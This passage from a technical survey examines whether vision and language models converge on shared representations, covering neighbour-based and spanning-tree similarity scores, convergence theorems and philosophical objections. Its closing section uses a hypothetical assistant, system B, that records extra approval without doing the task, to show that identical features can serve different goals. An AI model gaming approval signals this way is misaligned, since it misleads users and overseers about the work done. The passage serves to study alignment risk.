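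The evidence that neighbours converge holds up after correction for chance, but in the BLOOMZ family it depends on how researchers treat a few extreme activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values and then scaled each representation to length 1. With this preparation, the middle-layer trends, after subtracting the average shuffled score, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When Shi and colleagues scaled the representations without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

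A more decisive test would use many model sizes, vary width and depth separately, and choose the layers and preprocessing before computing any scores.

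## What is shared: neighbours, distances and the size of the test set

Vision and language models share more nearest neighbours than expected by chance, but most of the evidence for this comes from 1,024 captioned images. An input's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the set. The closest match to a photograph of a sports car may be a lorry in a small collection, but the same model of car from the same angle in a large one. Two networks that agree on neighbours in the small collection may therefore disagree in the large one.

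### Searching among millions of images

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in two much larger collections. One had a million pairs from Wikipedia, and the other had 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, which would have produced easy matches. They mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with a 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

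With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, or about one match across all 1,024 queries. But when k was always 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew.

The fall persisted when the researchers chose the best layers separately for each size, tried other models, or replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words written by Google's Gemini model. They found the same pattern between text and video and between text and audio, in collections of up to 100,000 clips.

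Some scores, however, stay well above zero as the collection grows. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every collection size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35% to 45%.

The relationship between ability and similarity also depends on k. Among a million pairs, better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 than weaker ones when k was 10, but similarity rose with ability again when k was 1% of the collection.

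### Why a fixed k becomes a finer test

Suppose two models group inputs into the same broad categories, such as dogs or bridges, but rank neighbours within each category independently. Each category contains 1% of the inputs. Among 1,000 inputs, a category has about ten members, so with k = 10 both models' neighbour lists include nearly all of them and mKNN is close to 1. Among a million inputs, a category has 10,000 members, and two independent lists of ten have an expected overlap of 10/10,000, or 0.001. The score falls even though neither model has changed, because the larger test set measures agreement on the closest 0.001% of inputs rather than agreement on categories.

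Shi and colleagues prove a more general version. In model A, a boundary around an input encloses its k nearest neighbours. In model B, some of these neighbours may be farther away than inputs from outside the boundary. Each outside input that replaces a neighbour reduces the overlap by one, so the expected number of replacements determines the overlap, up to an error that shrinks as k grows. Adding inputs shrinks the boundary, because closer neighbours become available. If the differences between the two models' distances don't shrink as fast as the boundary does, a larger share of the neighbours changes.

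They measured this on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO. Between vision and language models, the median mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The rate of decline depended on the kind of pair:

| Pair of models | Typical change in mKNN when the test set doubles |
|---|---|
| Language models that differ only in their seed | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
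| Chance agreement | −50% |

When k was the same fraction of the test set, the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. Researchers can therefore compare mKNN scores across test sets of different sizes if they keep this fraction fixed. The rule was less accurate for k = 1, where the differences were as large as 19%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the fall Koepke and colleagues report comes at least partly from the change of scale. They are right, but the fall is still informative, because although agreement is harder to reach on the larger test sets, models of the same kind agree on them much more than a vision model and a language model do.

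Some fine agreement may still remain. In the example with categories, the score can't exceed 100 times chance, whereas a score of 0.008 among 15 million pairs is about 12,000 times chance. But Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches left in the largest collections were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. They also argue that a high multiple of chance isn't evidence of a single shared representation, since identical representations would agree at every scale.

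### Broad categories and finer distinctions

ImageNet's class labels offer a more direct way to separate coarse agreement from fine agreement. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on ImageNet photographs, using long captions generated by Gemini, and expressed their agreement as a percentage of the agreement between vision models. It was 83% to 92% when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA, calculated here as the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances.

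The difference arises because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the top three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. Adding the rest lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models, so the lower-variance directions aren't just noise. Models of the same kind share them, but vision and language models arrange them differently.

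It is less clear that the disagreement lies mainly within categories. For images of a single class, RSA between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the vision standard. For class averages it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement among vision models, vision and language models agree about equally well on images within a class and on class averages, and better on both than on the ranking of all images together.

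Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Huh and colleagues had suggested that alignment might rise only to a limit set by the information an image and its caption share. If missing information were the only obstacle, much longer descriptions should keep closing the gap. But one captioning model wrote all the descriptions, and it may have left out the same visual details at every length.

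### Several captions for one image

The usual test pairs each image with exactly one caption, but images in real collections can have several. In the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images had more than one caption before the researchers removed duplicates.

Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects mKNN using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each photograph. As they added captions, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. Adding images for each caption lowered it from 0.119 to 0.012.

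Once a photograph of a beach has 11 captions, the nearest neighbours of one caption are mostly the other ten. The vision model has only one copy of that photograph, so the photograph's neighbours must be different photographs. This mismatch lowers the mKNN score even if both models group beaches together. As the same captions were added, CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall in mKNN as a flaw in the procedure rather than evidence that the models differ.

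### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that alignment keeps rising as language models improve. They went back to the original 1,024 pairs with k = 10 and fitted a line relating alignment to benchmark performance for 19 older models. They then checked how well that line fit 36 newer ones.

The table gives R², which compares the line's squared errors with those from predicting the group's average. It is 1 if the line predicts perfectly, 0 if it does as well as the average, and negative if it does worse. At −1.75, the line's squared errors are 2.75 times those from predicting the average.

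| Benchmark | What it tests | R², older models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The line still had some predictive value for the two benchmarks closest to ordinary language modelling. On the other four, alignment levelled off or fell among the strongest models. This may be because later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, raises benchmark scores without bringing the model's representations closer to those of vision models. But recent models without such training also fell short of the line.

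A negative R² shows that the old line is wrong for the new models, but alignment could still be related to ability. R² also tends to be lower for groups whose alignment scores lie close together, because their average is then already a good prediction. The newer models all have public weights, so the result doesn't cover leading commercial systems, whose activations outsiders cannot record.

### Minimum spanning trees

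Gröger and colleagues, who introduced calibration by shuffling, concluded that models converge in their local neighbourhoods but not in their overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this contrast mixes up two differences between the measures. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global score that is based on the minimum spanning tree and ignores exact distances.

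A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point without forming a loop. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. For example, put five points on a line at A = 0, B = 1, C = 3, D = 8 and E = 9.5. To build the tree, go through the pairs from the shortest distance to the longest, and keep a link only if it joins two groups that have no connection yet:

1. A–B, length 1: keep.
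2. D–E, length 1.5: keep.
3. B–C, length 2: keep.
4. A–C, length 3: skip, because a path through B already joins them.
5. C–D, length 5: keep. All five points now have a connection.

The tree has four links. A tree on m inputs has m − 1 links, and the overlap between two models is the number of links their trees share, divided by m − 1. If a second model swapped the positions of D and E, its tree would contain C–E instead of C–D, and the overlap would be 0.75.

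Using the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, You and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models. All 204 model pairs had more tree overlap than expected by chance, even after correction for the search over layers. The overlap generally rose with model size and ranked the model pairs almost exactly as mKNN did (rank correlation 0.968).

### Why shared tree links mostly repeat shared neighbours

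The match is close because every point's link to its nearest neighbour must be in the minimum spanning tree. If a tree left one of these links out, adding it would create a loop containing a second, longer link from the same point. Removing the longer link would leave a spanning tree with a smaller total length, so the original tree wasn't the minimum.

In the five-point example, three of the four links (A–B, B–C and D–E) join a point to its nearest neighbour, but the fourth, C–D, does not. Shi and colleagues call such links bridges because they connect groups that nearest-neighbour links leave separate.

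They measured both kinds of link for 136 pairs of vision and language models on 2,047 inputs. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees. But they also made up 84% to 85% of the links in each tree, so a figure close to 88% follows almost automatically from how the trees work. Tree overlap therefore largely measures nearest-neighbour overlap again, and its rise with model size is weak evidence of any more global similarity.

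The additional information is in the bridges, whose overlap was above chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. Shi and colleagues also tested whether this overlap grew with model size in the BLOOMZ family at the last layer, but could not establish that it did (p = 0.23). There is good evidence that vision and language models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but not that larger models share more of it.

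### Requiring the distances to match

You and colleagues next asked whether the links that two models share also have similar lengths. They divided each model's distances by its 90th percentile to put them on a common scale, then gave each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two models. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and how much of the original scores remained on average.

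| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test is bound to give a lower score, so the more informative result is that scores rose less steeply with model size as τ fell, for both neighbours and trees. The same happened with a different distance measure and with 143 pairs of video and language models. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

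The percentages in the first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10% to 20% between the models. This is only modest agreement, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

The results for neighbours and trees differed clearly only under stricter tests. At τ = 0.001, every pair of models scored above chance on neighbours, and 85.3% did on trees. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% and 40.2%. This gap may reflect the number of links compared more than any difference between local and global structure. A tree on 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, while ten neighbours for each input give 10,240, so there are many more chances for neighbour lengths to match almost exactly.

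### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues arrange these kinds of agreement by what implies what. In a slightly simplified form, each condition below guarantees the ones after it:

1. All distances are equal in the two models.
2. All distances are equal after multiplying those of one model by a single number. Linear CKA is 1 exactly when this holds.
3. The order of all distances, from shortest to longest, is the same. RSA with rank correlation is then 1.
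4. Each input ranks the other inputs in the same order.
5. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours, so mKNN is 1.

The reverse implications fail. Replacing every distance with its square root, for example, preserves their order but not their proportions.

The order of all distances determines the minimum spanning tree, because the construction uses only that order. The tree doesn't determine the neighbours, though. If C moves from 3 to 6 in the five-point example, the tree keeps the same four links, but C's nearest neighbour changes from B to D.

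The neighbours don't determine the tree either, even if we know how all the others rank by distance from each point. Take four points at (0, 0), (2.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), which form nearly a rectangle. The tree contains the two short sides and the top, which has length 2, rather than the bottom, which has length 2.1. Moving the second point to (1.9, 0) makes the bottom shorter than the top, so it replaces the top in the tree, but every ranking stays the same. The rankings don't capture this change because the top and bottom have no point in common, and each ranking compares only distances from a single point.

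Huh and colleagues' idealised argument predicts agreement on all distances, the strongest condition in the list, but their main evidence is mKNN, which tests the weakest. Their hypothesis predicts a rise in mKNN, but so do much weaker hypotheses.

The ordering applies only to perfect agreement, which real models never reach, so a CKA of 0.8 doesn't guarantee any particular mKNN. Two models can roughly agree on distances without having the same nearest neighbours, for instance if an input's tenth and eleventh neighbours are almost equally far away.

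Vision and language models differ in how far apart they place individual pairs of inputs, and changing the scale would not remove the difference. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a formula that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so the models do not rank the distances in the same order.

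### Which conclusions really conflict

Some of these disagreements arise because the papers address different questions. Gröger and colleagues call the shared structure local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse, but both descriptions fit a score based on ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The score is local because it depends only on each input's neighbourhood, and coarse because that neighbourhood contains about 1% of the set. The original upward trend and its disappearance among a million pairs are also compatible, since they concern neighbourhoods of very different sizes.

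The high CKA on ImageNet is also consistent with the finding that calibrated CKA loses much of its tendency to rise with ability. Two models can agree strongly on the main directions without larger models agreeing more closely than smaller ones.

The findings on whether alignment still rises among recent language models are closer to a real conflict. Herbst and colleagues found that alignment correlates positively with MMLU scores, whereas Koepke and colleagues found that the earlier trend line no longer fits on the same benchmark. Both can be true if alignment rises at first and then levels off. The two findings would lead to opposite predictions only for still stronger models. Tests of those models should use detailed captions, because short ones limit how high the alignment scores can go.

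The evidence still conflicts on whether convergence grows beyond local neighbourhoods. You et al. infer from the trees that it does, but the bridges don't yet support that inference. Koepke et al. found that newer models also fell short of the older trends in calibrated CKA and RSA on all six benchmarks. However, both teams calibrated the highest score over all layers, which can itself distort a trend in CKA.

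The last dispute is about what should count as convergence. Koepke and colleagues require agreement on fine distinctions. They compare the models to animals with different senses, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species perceives it, such as the bat's world of echoes. The weaker version of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis allows for such differences where one kind of input lacks information that the other contains. The two views differ on details that a caption does describe. If vision and language models continue to arrange those details differently as both improve, missing information can't explain the difference.

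## Why networks would converge, and to what

Similarity scores measure how alike the representations in today's networks are. Whether those representations should grow more alike, and what they would converge to, depends on what causes the similarity. Huh and colleagues propose three causes, which they call pressures, and work out what one idealised kind of learner would converge to.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

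Training searches a class of functions for one that minimizes the average loss on the data, often with a penalty on complicated solutions. The class of functions, the loss, and the penalty each create a pressure toward convergence.

The multitask scaling hypothesis, introduced in the first section, concerns the data and the loss. It holds that more tasks leave fewer workable representations. Huh and colleagues add that objectives such as predicting the next word already contain many different tasks. Having fewer workable representations produces convergence only if those that remain resemble one another. They need not, because more tasks narrow down what information a layer must contain without determining its geometry. For example, the four-input layers X and Z from the section on similarity scores have a CKA of 0.28, yet a linear readout can perform exactly the same tasks on both, so adding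 a thousand such tasks would rule out neither layer.

The capacity hypothesis concerns the class of functions a network can compute. If an objective has one best representation, small networks may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations, while large networks can all reach it. This assumes that a single best representation exists and, if the networks have different objectives, that those objectives share it. XOR is a simple counterexample to the first assumption, because the difference network and the sum network both solve it perfectly with different Gram matrices, and a larger network can implement either one.

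The simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to explain which of these solutions networks find. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in bigger networks. The hypothesis assumes that all the networks favour the same kind of simplicity, which can fail. In Braun and colleagues' two-layer linear networks, penalising all the weights selects one Gram matrix, while penalising the activations and the readout weights usually selects another.

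Simplicity therefore has to do most of the work, since the other two pressures leave X and Z equally acceptable.

### The endpoint for a contrastive learner

A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs put together at random. Huh and colleagues show what its representation approaches:

1. The world produces a sequence of discrete events, and some instrument records each event as an observation.
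2. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing observations a and b as a pair from within a short time window, and P(a) the overall frequency of a. Positive pairs follow P(a, b). Negative pairs combine two independent draws, so they follow P(a)P(b).
3. If a share p of the training pairs is positive, the odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a)P(b)).
4. The learner scores a pair by the inner product of its two representations. The loss is smallest when this score equals the logarithm of the odds:

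⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)].

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so the learner's kernel is the PMI table plus a constant.

For example, suppose lemons and knives each make up 10% of observations, and 3% of the pairs consist of a lemon followed by a knife. If the two were independent, the share would be 1%, so their PMI is log 3, or about 1.10.

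A table of numbers can be a table of inner products only if it gives no vector a negative squared length. Huh and colleagues prove that PMI plus a suitable constant meets this requirement if the world is smooth enough. They call the smoothness condition somewhat strict, but doubt that convergence requires the inner products to match these values exactly.

So far the argument covers only one kind of observation. To connect photographs with text, Huh and colleagues assume that each event has exactly one photograph and one description, and that different events never share either. Photographs and descriptions are then two sets of names for the same events. Renaming events doesn't change how often they occur together, so the PMI table is the same for both. The constant cancels when you compute distances, so every distance is the same for the two learners.

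Real captions break this assumption. Suppose limes also make up 10% of observations but appear with knives only as often as chance predicts, in 1% of pairs. The PMI is 1.10 for lemon and knife, and 0 for lime and knife. If a writer calls both fruits "citrus", the text has a single item with a frequency of 20%, which appears with knives in 4% of pairs. Its PMI with knives is log 2, or about 0.69. The vision model has two values where the language model has one, and no amount of training on those captions can recover the difference.

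The same step also requires both learners to sample events at the same rates and use matching time windows. Photographers and writers record different things, so this is another substantial idealisation.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, converted the counts to pointwise mutual information (PMI), and arranged the colours in three dimensions to match. They also arranged 20 colour words in three dimensions, using the distances between the words in two language models. The arrangements from photographs and from language both roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. Huh and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, without computing a similarity score, and colour words are a favourable case because each corresponds fairly directly to something a camera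 records.

### What equal outputs determine

Contrastive training acts directly on inner products. Classifiers and language models are trained on their outputs instead, and there the question is how much the outputs reveal about the layer that produces them. These models usually calculate the probability of a label or next token y as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the final representation of the input and g(y) is a learned vector for y.

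Roeder and colleagues showed in 2021 that if two such models give the same probabilities, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, restates the result. The argument is short. Pick a reference label y₀ and compare it with any other label:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

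If the models agree on all probabilities, they agree on the left-hand side. Suppose f(x) has M numbers. Choose M labels whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ be the matrix for the same labels in the other model. Then

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

The same matrix works for every input. Such labels exist only if there are more labels than dimensions and their vectors span the whole space. GPT-2 easily meets both conditions, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in its final layer.

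The theorem is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that a task barely constrains the hidden layer. It determines the representation only up to a linear map, so X and Z count as equivalent. It also covers only the final representation, and it requires a full set of exact probabilities, which carry much more information than a few correct answers.

Nielsen and colleagues show that exactness matters by proving that two models can have almost the same output probabilities even when no linear map comes close to matching their final representations. In their first model, the label vectors point in different directions, and each input's representation is closest in direction to the vector of its correct label. In the second model, the labels swap directions, and the representations of each label's inputs move with it. Lengthening all the label vectors pushes the probability that both models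 give the correct label toward 1, so their outputs become nearly identical while their representations stay as different as before.

The table shows the effect. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence between outputs | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
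| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss without having similar representations, because the loss barely depends on the probabilities they give to very unlikely labels. Whether a model gives a photograph of a cat a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of being a spaceship depends partly on where it places "spaceship" relative to "cat", but the difference hardly affects the KL divergence or the training loss.

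Their trained example, the image classifiers from the first section with a final representation of only two numbers, is weaker than the theorem. Two of these classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier and between automobiles and horses in the other.

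Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, which gives adequate weight to unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. In small synthetic tasks, however, wider networks were closer to each other in both this distance and their representations, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

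### Differences that survive unlimited data

Shi and colleagues proved that in one simple model, the linear autoencoder, differences between training runs persist no matter how much data is used. The model compresses its input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W, so its representation is Ex and its output is WEx. Because W is a linear readout, many representations give equally good reconstructions, and something other than the loss must determine which one the model learns.

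Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine that selection. With a single unit, the weights are two numbers, e and w, and the loss depends only on their product. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to ew. Then e changes at the rate −wG and w at the rate −eG, so e² and w² both change at the rate −2ewG. The difference e² − w² therefore stays at its starting value. For matrices, the conserved quantity is EEᵀ − WᵀW.

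Suppose the inputs vary equally in two directions and each of two units handles one of them. Perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1 for both units. In one run, both units start with e² − w² = 0 and end at e = w = 1. In another, the first unit starts with e² − w² = 3.75 and ends at e = 2 and w = 0.5, while the second ends at e = w = 1. Both runs reconstruct perfectly, but the second run's representation is twice as long in one direction, and the CKA between the two representations is 0.86. More data can't remove this difference, because the data determine only the product ew.

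Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, does help. Among all weights with ew = 1, e² + w² is smallest when e and w are equal, so both runs move toward equal e and w. All the best solutions on a given training set then have the same Gram matrix, as in Braun and colleagues' minimum-weight-norm networks. Tying the weights so that W is the transpose of E has the same effect.

Shi and colleagues checked this with 48 pairs of autoencoders at each of several training-set sizes. Without weight decay, no pair reached a CKA of 0.99, and neither did any of 500 pairs trained as if on unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when they had 4,096 or more training examples. The subspaces the autoencoders used converged either way, so they ended up with the same information, but whether they also ended up with the same geometry depended on the training procedure.

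### The same order on different scales

A second theorem concerns two learners that learn from the same relation between inputs but have different objectives. One uses InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss that trains a network to pick an input's true partner out of a group, and the other uses the spectral contrastive loss. InfoNCE leads to inner products that follow PMI, which is the logarithm of P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)), while the spectral loss leads to inner products that follow the ratio itself.

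For a finite set of inputs with a suitably balanced distribution, Shi and colleagues show how the two sets of distances are related. After scaling every representation to length 1, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

under the spectral loss, where t is the temperature, which controls how sharply partners concentrate on the most similar inputs. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 1 become about 0.36 and 1.26. The larger was five times the smaller, and is now only 3.5 times as large.

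The formula preserves the order of all distances. With enough data, the two learners therefore agree on every input's nearest neighbours and on the minimum spanning tree, but their CKA stays below 1. This shows that a difference in objectives alone can produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported for pretrained models, which share neighbours but not distances.

In simulations that met the theorem's assumptions, the order of all 28 distances among eight inputs matched in 94 of 96 pairs of networks after about 17 billion training examples. After 268 million, it matched in none. Shi and colleagues attribute the need for so many examples to how exact the test is.

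Several predictions then failed in trained networks, which fall outside the theorems' assumptions. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers and contrastive networks on CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10:

- All 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on nearest neighbours. A curve that preserves order removed only 15% of the mismatch left by a linear fit, whereas the theorem's own formula would have allowed it to remove all of it.
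- Without weight decay, pairs of classifiers agreed on neighbours in all 96 cases at 250,000 images. Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.
- Starting from small weights, which should have worked about as well as weight decay, fell short of it under momentum, a standard variant of gradient descent.

Some of the mechanism carried over to a classifier. When its final linear part was trained by gradient flow, imbalances in the starting weights made runs differ more, and weight decay removed the excess difference in distances. Momentum created further imbalances. The autoencoder theorem thus identifies a real source of variation, but the contrastive theorem does not yet explain why practical networks differ.

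### Training data or training objective

Comparisons of existing models give some evidence about which parts of training matter. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) calculated CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image collections. Pairs that were relatively similar on one collection were usually relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.76 between collections.

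The models clustered by training objective more clearly than by architecture or size. Models trained to match images with text were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent pattern of similarities across collections. Comparisons between image-text models and models trained on labels were the least consistent.

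This is suggestive evidence that the objective shapes representations, but the study measures how stable similarities are, not what makes networks converge. The models' objectives also varied with their training data. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k had learned from labels. Balestriero and LeCun's experiment on Flickr30k gives clearer evidence that the objective matters, because it changed a text model's objective while keeping the captions the same.

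Ciernik and colleagues' results also complicate the multitask argument. On image datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. No pairs of models were accurate but dissimilar on these datasets, whereas many were on ImageNet. They suggest that varied images offer more contextual clues, and so more ways to succeed. A broader range of images might then permit more solutions instead of fewer, although the models were tested on these datasets and had not trained on most of them.

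Separate evidence supports the influence of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text embedding models on common English words and found that their representations agreed more for frequent words than for rarer ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, the same rate at which the error of an average shrinks as the sample grows. This fits the idea that scarce data leaves noise in a representation, but doesn't prove it, because frequent and rare words also differ in other ways.

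Their model of a representation combines these influences:

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise.

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, such as being yellow or edible, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list z is the same for all networks, but the strengths m and the directions in A depend on a network's objective and architecture. Inputs that share many attributes can therefore be close neighbours in two networks, even if the distances between them differ.

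Bangachev and colleagues propose that networks converge to this table of objects and attributes. In support, they report that sparse autoencoder features often matched better between vision and language models than the original representations did. They also say the field has no consensus on the endpoint.

### Reality or human records

Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge on a model of reality. Events in the world give rise to both photographs and sentences, and knowing the statistics of those events would help with almost any task. If the laws of nature are simple, a bias toward simplicity should favour the same model. They compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get closer and closer to the truth.

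*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. The contrastive learner approaches a table of how often things occur together in its data. People choose what to photograph and write about, so the table reflects their habits as well as the world. If cooks photograph lemons beside knives more often than the two appear together in ordinary kitchens, the learner's PMI will match the photographs. On this reading, which draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, human practice connects images with words, and the shared geometry reflects that practice at one point in time, though the practice keeps changing.

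The derivation does not favor any of these readings. Huh and colleagues note that an "event" can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, so the mathematics would also hold for a world made up only of captioned stock photographs.

A different objection is that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents "dog", and is an error in the case of the horse, or represents "dog or badly lit horse". This would remain undetermined even if two networks shared the state exactly. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses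 the state. They consider the evidence compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, think that text, images, sound and brain recordings may well share one underlying structure. But they point out that all of these data come from humans on Earth, so the structure could reflect human brains, human surroundings or the methods for producing embeddings. Agreement between photographs and captions can't rule out these possibilities, since people made both.

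Data that depend less on human choices are a better test. Borrell and colleagues' results on galaxies partly support both sides. The models had in common information about physical quantities that no human convention created, but also a bias from how telescopes sample the sky.

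## How shared features can serve different goals

Two systems with identical representations can have different goals, because their readouts can weight the same features differently.

### Different weights on the same features

Write φ for the features that a system assigns to an option and w for its weights, one for each feature. The system values the option at

w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

and chooses the option with the highest value. Similarity scores depend only on φ.

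Suppose two assistants, systems A and B, share two features. Feature φ₁ measures whether the assistant has fulfilled the user's request, and φ₂ measures how much approval is recorded in its log. System A gives weight only to φ₁, and system B gives weight only to φ₂.

| Option | Features φ | Value for A, w = (1, 0) | Value for B, w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task and receive approval | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
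| Do nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Record extra approval without doing the task | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |

If training offers only the first two options, A and B always make the same choice. When the third becomes available, B takes it and A still does the task. CKA between their feature layers is 1 throughout, because the layers are identical.

Each choice depends only on the difference between the options' features. In training that difference is always (1, 1), so any weights with a positive sum make the right choice, even (1, −0.9). In general, if the differences seen in training don't span the feature space, the training choices don't constrain the part of w perpendicular to those differences.

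A and B could come from the same program with different seeds. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the weights until (1, 1) has a value of 1. The two features are equal in every training option, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) therefore ends at (1, 0), which is system A, and one that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), which is system B.

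If both runs started near zero, both would end at about (0.5, 0.5), so a bias in training can make readouts converge too. A network with this shared readout does the task when the alternative is (0, 1.5), but it would switch to any option that leaves the task undone and has more than 2 units of approval.

The layer's geometry also influences which readout results from training. If the layer encodes approval ten times as strongly, as (φ₁, 10φ₂), training from zero weights ends with weights of 1/101 and 10/101. The resulting readout assigns about 1.49 to the third option and 1 to the first, so it behaves like B. Two networks with the same geometry and training procedure are therefore somewhat more likely to end up with similar weights, but not necessarily the ones their developers intended.

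Robotics researchers face the same problem when they learn a reward from human teaching. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the reward w·φ and considers teaching that leaves some features underspecified. It proposes using statistical patterns in the teaching data to find those features, then asking people to compare options that highlight them. In the example above, one comparison between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would distinguish A from B.

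### One direction out of a thousand

Two real networks never have identical features, and a small difference can matter a great deal if the goal depends on it. Take two layers, each with 1,000 uncorrelated directions of equal variance. They share 999 directions, and the last one in the second layer is independent of everything in the first. Because all the variances are equal, they cancel out of the formula for linear CKA. With enough inputs, what remains is

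CKA = 999 / 1,000 = 0.999.

If each system values options only by its own unshared direction, the systems' values are unrelated, and they agree on about half of choices between two options. If the unshared directions had only a tenth of the variance of the others, CKA would be about 0.99999.

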